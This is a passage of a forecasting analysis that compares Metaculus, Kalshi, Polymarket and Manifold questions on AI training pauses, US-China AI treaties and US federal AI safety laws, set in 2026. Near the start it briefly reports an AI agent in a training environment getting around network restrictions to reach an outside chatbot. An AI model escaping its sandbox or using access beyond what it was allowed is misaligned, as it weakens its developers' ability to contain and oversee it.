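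OpenAI's September pause was much broader. On September 20 an AI agent in a training environment got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot on the internet. According to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), the halt covered training and evaluation of the latest generation of models, plus any use of those models with tools. ChatGPT stayed available to the public. OpenAI announced the halt on September 25 and later gave its dates as September 20 to October 1. OpenAI said at the time that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

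OpenAI's eleven-day halt would probably have resolved the third Metaculus question Yes. OpenAI announced the halt, cited safety and stopped training its most advanced models, and the question set no minimum length. The main difficulty is that OpenAI defined the halt by generation of model rather than by size of training run, so a large run on an older model might have continued and a small run on a new one would have stopped. This makes no practical difference if the latest models were the only ones in very large runs.

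The announcement came less than nine months after the question's deadline. It allows a rough test of the rates that the forecasts imply, though it doesn't make the forecast of 2.5% wrong. At a constant rate, 2.5% with six months left implies a 3.6% chance of an announcement between January 1 and September 25, 2026. The later forecast of 0.1% with sixty days left implies about 0.4%. The September pause therefore favours the earlier, higher rate by about eight to one. This comparison is harsh on the late forecasters, who only had to judge the last weeks of 2025 and could have expected a different rate in 2026, when models were more capable and that summer's hacks had given companies a reason to stop.

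On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining of its next models by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic delays training of next AI models until January* said the delay was meant to improve the models' security and their alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. If these were the company's only very large runs, the delay had the same effect as a pause on all runs above some size. But the runs had not begun, so Metaculus would have had to decide whether postponing them counted as "pausing".

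The table compares the four announcements with three of the wordings, ignoring deadlines. Its judgements are interpretations of the text, not rulings by the platforms.

| Announcement in 2026 | A model paused over a dangerous capability (Metaculus) | All training runs above a certain size (Metaculus) | Any model or any AI research (Kalshi) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
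| Anthropic, August | Doubtful | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, September | Doubtful | Probably | Yes |
| Anthropic, November | Doubtful | Arguable | Probably |

Nothing in 2026 clearly matches the wording on a joint statement. The nearest candidate is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if needed. Nolan reported that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours. That is two companies, not three, and they backed a request to the government without limiting their own models. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that he was considering a voluntary pause with rivals. No such pause has turned up.

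The 2026 pauses were also far smaller than the one the 2023 letter requested. Each company acted alone, for weeks rather than six months, and outsiders had no agreed way to verify the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made this criticism to Nolan, calling for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. None of these events proves wrong a forecaster who gave the letter's proposal almost no chance.

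A company's motive for pausing is harder to judge than the scope of the pause. Nolan noted that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more careful. OpenAI wrote that the new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The Metaculus question on large runs avoids having to judge motive, because a company only has to cite safety. Kalshi's contract requires the pause to be "for safety reasons", which in practice means accepting the reason given by the company or the newspaper.

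### Settlement and the October market

OpenAI's August statement meets Kalshi's wording on almost any reading, and the full terms accept OpenAI as a source. The contract should therefore have closed early and paid Yes, but we found no settlement record. If Kalshi settled it that way, the June prices of 10% and 13% have Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.76. Thin trading may explain a small part of that error. Most of it probably came from traders who doubted that a pause was likely or expected Kalshi to read its rules narrowly.

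Smaller markets on Manifold had similar problems of definition. *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* stood at 25%, with only three traders, in an undated copy. It counts delays to product releases, so it could cover OpenAI's decision on September 28 to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*), even though that decision did not itself stop any training. But the market defines a major company as one with a market capitalization above $100 billion or annual revenue above $50 billion. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded at the time, so a strict reader could say that it had no market capitalization. Anthropic's delay in November avoids this problem because the company had gone public just over a week earlier.

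Another Manifold question, on whether OpenAI would voluntarily pause "capabilities R&D" before 2027, stood at 16% in both the late-2024 and February 2025 copies. The September halt is an obvious candidate for such a pause, though OpenAI may have continued other capabilities work. No record survives of the number of traders or any later price.

By autumn, real-money markets implied a much higher chance of a pause. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reproduced a post from Polymarket's own account on October 10. With 21 days left, 40% implies a chance of about 2.4% per day. That is roughly fifty times the daily rate implied by Kalshi's 10% in June, which was about 0.05% for any of four companies. The increase followed two pauses by OpenAI and calls for a slowdown from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

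No rules, trading volume or settlement record has been found for the October contract. The Milwaukee Sun's account of the voluntary steps Amodei listed on November 30 does not include a training halt in October, which suggests that the contract settled No. But some of Anthropic's high-risk training environments were still on hold at the end of August. If any were still on hold in October, a contract worded as loosely as Kalshi's might have settled Yes without any new decision by the company.

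## An international treaty and a US federal law

A company can pause on its own, but a treaty needs several governments to agree, and a federal law needs approval from both houses of Congress and usually the president. Forecasters have mostly given both low odds since May 2023, when Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute published the results of a workshop on AI policy.

### The 2023 workshop

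*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) describes a two-day workshop with about 20 participants, some of them Metaculus Pro Forecasters and the rest specialists in AI or AI policy. The organizers wrote four scenarios for 2030, from a lasting pause to human extinction, and asked the specialists which developments would lead to each. They turned the answers into forecasting questions for small teams, each with at least one Pro Forecaster. Each published figure is the median of, on average, only five or six forecasts.

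The participants thought the US was unlikely to take action before 2027 that would noticeably reduce existential risk. For 2027, they gave a 15% chance that there would be limits on computing capacity by then, and a 7% chance that there would be restrictions on how software can call language models, meant to stop models from improving themselves. They also gave a 15% chance that by 2026 the government would require companies to report large training runs.

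Participants put the chance of US limits on computing by 2025 at 10% without a "moderate AI catastrophe" and 30% with one. The threshold for such a catastrophe was low, since a disaster counted if it led a senior official of one permanent member of the UN Security Council to voice concern publicly. Participants put the chance of one by 2030 at 80%. The 10% and 30% forecasts are consistent with the 15% for limits by 2027 only if the chance of such a catastrophe by 2025 was at most 25%, because 10% + 0.25 × 20% is already 15%.

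The reporting requirement came within six months, when President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Aldred did not specify whether an executive order would count. On an ordinary reading it would, and the 15% forecast scores 0.72. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The government did not impose the limits on computing, and a Metaculus question on whether the United States would restrict computing before 2026 resolved No.

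Participants gave a 16% chance that the United States and China would sign a treaty by 2030 requiring mutual transparency about large training runs. They gave a higher chance, 50%, that three of the largest laboratories would jointly commit before 2027 to constrain the development or deployment of capabilities. The closest match is an accord that six AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which clearly limits what a company may build or release.

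### Signing a treaty and being party to one

Two Metaculus questions cover a US-China treaty that "controls or monitors AI development", a broader category than the workshop's transparency treaty. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development be signed* requires both countries to sign, while *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both to be parties. The last row of each group in the table comes from Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*, which lists the two questions together.

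| Question | Date of copy | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by both | Late 2024 | 19 | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| Signed by both | August to October 2025 | 26 | 26% | 40% | 50% |
| Both are parties | October 2024 | Unknown | 20% | 30% | 37% |
| Both are parties | Mid-2025 | Unknown | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| Both are parties | August to October 2025 | 22 | 16% | 25% | Unknown |

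A government that signs a treaty usually signals that it intends to join. It accepts the treaty's obligations when it ratifies, and becomes a party once the treaty is also in force. A US president can sign alone but needs the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting before ratifying. Manifold's *(250M Subsidy) Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty*, about a proposed ban on large training runs outside an international body's remit, counts a completed ratification even if the treaty has not taken effect, but does not count a signature. No record of that market's price survives.

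The gap between signing a treaty and joining it can last for decades. The United States and China both signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and neither has ratified it. But New START, the 2010 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect ten months after the presidents signed it. A US president can also make some binding agreements without the Senate, in which case there may be no gap.

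If three-quarters of signed treaties bind both countries two years after signature, and signing is equally likely in every year, the late-2024 signing forecasts imply a 17% chance that both countries will be parties by 2030 and a 49% chance by 2040. If only half do, the chances are 11% and 33%. Metaculus's forecasts of both being parties were 20% and 37%. Ratification can therefore account for the whole gap between the signing forecasts and Metaculus's forecasts of both being parties at 2030. At 2040, it accounts for about two-thirds of the gap under the first assumption and all of it under the second.

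The remainder doesn't support strong conclusions. If the 19 forecasters were a random sample of people who might have answered, there would be a 94% chance that the wider group's median lay between their sixth-lowest and sixth-highest forecasts. On a question about 2040, those two forecasts could easily be 30 points apart. Different people may also have answered the two questions.

Later changes suggest that the signing forecast was the unreliable one. Its 2040 figure fell by 21 points while the number of forecasters rose by seven. Deadline decay alone would have lowered it by only about two points, to 69%. The forecast on being parties hardly moved before mid-2025. By the autumn the two forecasts were much more consistent. Under the first assumption above, a 40% chance of signing by 2035 implies a 25% chance of both being parties, which matches the Metaculus figure.

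A third question, on Metaculus, drew a much larger crowd of 144 forecasters. In a copy of the question from about June 2026, they gave a 9% chance that the two countries would reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029. That is about 3.6% a year, roughly half the yearly rate implied by the autumn 2025 forecast of a signed treaty. The lower rate is reasonable because a treaty that only monitors development would not count as limiting it.

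### The Council of Europe convention and other outcomes

A binding AI treaty already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. States that ratify it must keep AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

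The convention falls far short of resolving the US-China questions. China has not signed it, and it largely exempts research and development on systems not yet in use, which is the stage those questions concern. Joint statements also fall short. In 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement.

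Forecasters gave a much higher probability to a new institution, which need not restrain anyone. Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety be established* requires at least three members of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In September 2025, *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025), a Metaculus question about that forecast, resolved No, and the copy of its page shows the forecast at 46%. By about July 2026 the forecast was 35%, with 86 forecasters. The shorter time left before the deadline would alone have lowered it from 46% to about 38%, so there is little sign that forecasters changed their estimates of the yearly chance. The convention has at least four G7 signatories, but it set up a conference of its parties, which is hard to call a new AI safety organization.

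Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* has the strictest conditions. By the end of 2033, governments must have halted frontier training beyond a defined threshold or imposed strict limits meant to prevent artificial general intelligence. They must enforce these measures through inspections, chip controls, penalties or similar means. Either the United States, China, the EU and the UK must all take part, or a smaller coalition must commit to pressing the others, with credible threats of escalation. A ban on autonomous weapons alone would not qualify.

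The market price was 23% in March 2026, with nine traders. That is about 3.3% a year, nearly the same as the Metaculus rate for any US-China agreement to limit frontier AI. An enforced halt should be far less likely than a limit of any kind, even though the coalition route doesn't need China and the odds may rise as models improve. One of the two forecasts is probably wrong, and it is more likely the one from nine traders.

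For comparison, 48 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021) gave a 5% chance that it would sign one before 2031. These figures come from a copy of the page made in about autumn 2025.

### What a federal law must contain

Questions about a US "AI safety law" differ even more in their wording. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* resolves Yes only if a signed law forbids the creation or release of specific AI systems, limits how developers train them, bars them from certain uses, or requires human oversight. A law requiring every frontier developer to undergo safety audits might not qualify, even though one that only stopped chatbots from acting as companions to children might.

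Kalshi's rules, reproduced in Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, cover products that use large language models. They omit human oversight but add limits on foreign trade, so an export ban aimed specifically at AI software would count.

The Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest for 2026 used almost the opposite test. Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute* reproduces the Metaculus criteria, under which a law or executive order must impose a new safety duty on private companies, such as testing, incident reporting or access controls. The duty must depend on a model's general capability rather than its use or audience.

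The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes regulation* had a deadline of January 1, 2026. It counted any binding standard, prohibited use or enforceable compliance rule specific to AI, but not executive orders, research funding or study committees. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* requires an evaluation or licensing regime that could stop a developer from training or deploying a model. For this market, an executive order counts only if it survives the first 100 days after the opposing party takes the White House, so an order issued in 2026 might not resolve the market until 2029.

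The next table applies each wording to three possible laws. The entries are interpretations, not platform rulings.

| Wording | Audits and incident reports for frontier models | Licence needed to release a frontier model | Ban on companion chatbots for children | Executive orders count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Probably not | Yes | Probably | No |
| Kalshi | Probably not | Probably | Probably | No |
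| Astral Codex Ten contest | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| RAND | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Manifold, law in force | Only if a failed audit could block a model | Yes | No | Yes, if they last |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, tested some of these boundaries. It prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. RAND's question had already excluded it because the Act regulates what people publish rather than AI systems. Polymarket's contract for 2025 also resolved No, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. The Act was still the only bill listed as enacted in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a selective list last updated in August.

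### Federal forecasts for 2025

Forecasters and traders on larger platforms were rightly confident that no law would pass by the end of 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* shows its crowd's forecast falling from 4% on May 1, 2025 to 1% in mid-December. The forecast on a similar Metaculus question was 5% in August, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025), and 1% in early November. Kalshi's contract, open since May 2024, was at 6% in an undated report by Quiver, a site that tracks market data. None of the copies of these pages gives the number of forecasters or traders. Because no law passed, even the 6% forecast has a Brier score of only 0.004.

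Manifold's smaller markets were much less accurate. In June 2025 a Manifold page listed a 21% chance that the United States or California would require licences to train large models before 2026. Neither did, so the price scores 0.044. The same page gave an 18% chance that California would restrict the training of advanced AI before 2030. A California licence requirement would be such a restriction, so the first price makes sense only if traders saw a real chance of federal licensing within seven months. A simpler explanation is that traders neglected the licensing market, though no record survives of its price history or number of traders.

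The Manifold market on a law in force had four traders. An undated copy showed a 34% chance before 2026, 69% before 2029 and 66% before 2030. The last two figures are inconsistent, because any law that meets the 2029 deadline also meets the 2030 one.

Metaculus' *If Trump is elected president in 2024, will AI foundation model reporting requirements remain* (2025) lists a longer-dated question on whether a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029. The forecast fell from 35% in August 2025 to 25% in early November. The shorter time remaining would have lowered it only to about 33%, so most of the drop reflects a change of view.

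### Federal forecasts for 2026

Forecasts for 2026 started much higher.

| Date in 2026 | Question | Platform and participation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Astral Codex Ten contest | Manifold, 3 traders | 37% |
| March | AI regulation becomes law | Kalshi, traders unknown | 32% |
| About May 11 | AI safety bill | Polymarket, traders unknown | 30% |
| Mid-May | AI safety bill | Polymarket, $98,173 total volume | 28% |
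| May | Astral Codex Ten contest | Manifold, 34 traders | 26% |
| May, after a 7-point fall in a day | AI safety bill | Polymarket, traders unknown | 23% |
| June 3 | AI regulation becomes law | Kalshi, $7,100 total volume | 17% |
| About July | Astral Codex Ten contest | Metaculus, 820 forecasters | 21% |

Polymarket's sudden fall to 23% is hard to connect to any news. The market had only about $1,900 in open orders that week, so one modest trade could have caused it. About half of Kalshi's decline came from the approaching deadline, which alone would have lowered the probability from 32% to 25% by June 3.

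On May 6 Bloomberg Law reported that the administration was considering a system for vetting new models before release, and the Manifold price on the contest question rose by about 12 points in response. One automated trader wrote that it had reversed its bet after a language model estimated the chance at 45%. The order that followed in June was softer, making the review voluntary. Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, reported that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Metaculus listed the "watered down" order among the reasons for a lower forecast.

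### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 but do not take control until January. We found no price from after the election for any of these questions. If only the time remaining had changed, the last figures for the three 2026 questions would have fallen to between 2% and 4% by early December. That range may be slightly low for Polymarket, because Congress usually passes its annual defence bill in December, and a clause requiring human oversight of some military AI system could arguably meet the contract's wording.

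Congress was moving slowly before the election. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. Their draft would also have overridden state laws. Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the midterms. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

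By December there were three serious frontier bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act fits all five wordings most easily, because it would forbid companies to release an advanced model without a licence. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent evaluators. It would allow an agency to block a model, which might satisfy Polymarket's wording, but a strict reader could object that this is different from forbidding a model.

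The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. It is the closest of the three to what pause advocates want, and the only one with a Republican sponsor. Polymarket's rules mention both training limits and human oversight, but this law too would only authorize the regulator to impose the limits.

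The contest question is harder to call because it needs no vote in Congress. In *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord's six signatories have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The question would very likely resolve Yes if an executive order had imposed that duty, but a promise under a voluntary accord should not count. However, Hashim and colleagues say Schiff's licensing plan would in effect formalize the administration's current approach, so a company may already feel obliged to seek approval even though it isn't legally required.

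The midterms matter more for the Metaculus question on mandatory safety checks. Its deadline, January 20, 2029, is the last day of Trump's term, so for most of the remaining time Democrats will control Congress and Trump will be able to veto what they pass. Bills that have not passed by January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. A law like the SAFE AI Act would resolve the Metaculus question Yes on enactment, but most of its measures would take effect only 18 months later. If Trump signed it in mid-2027, the Manifold market on a law in force might not resolve Yes until the end of 2028.
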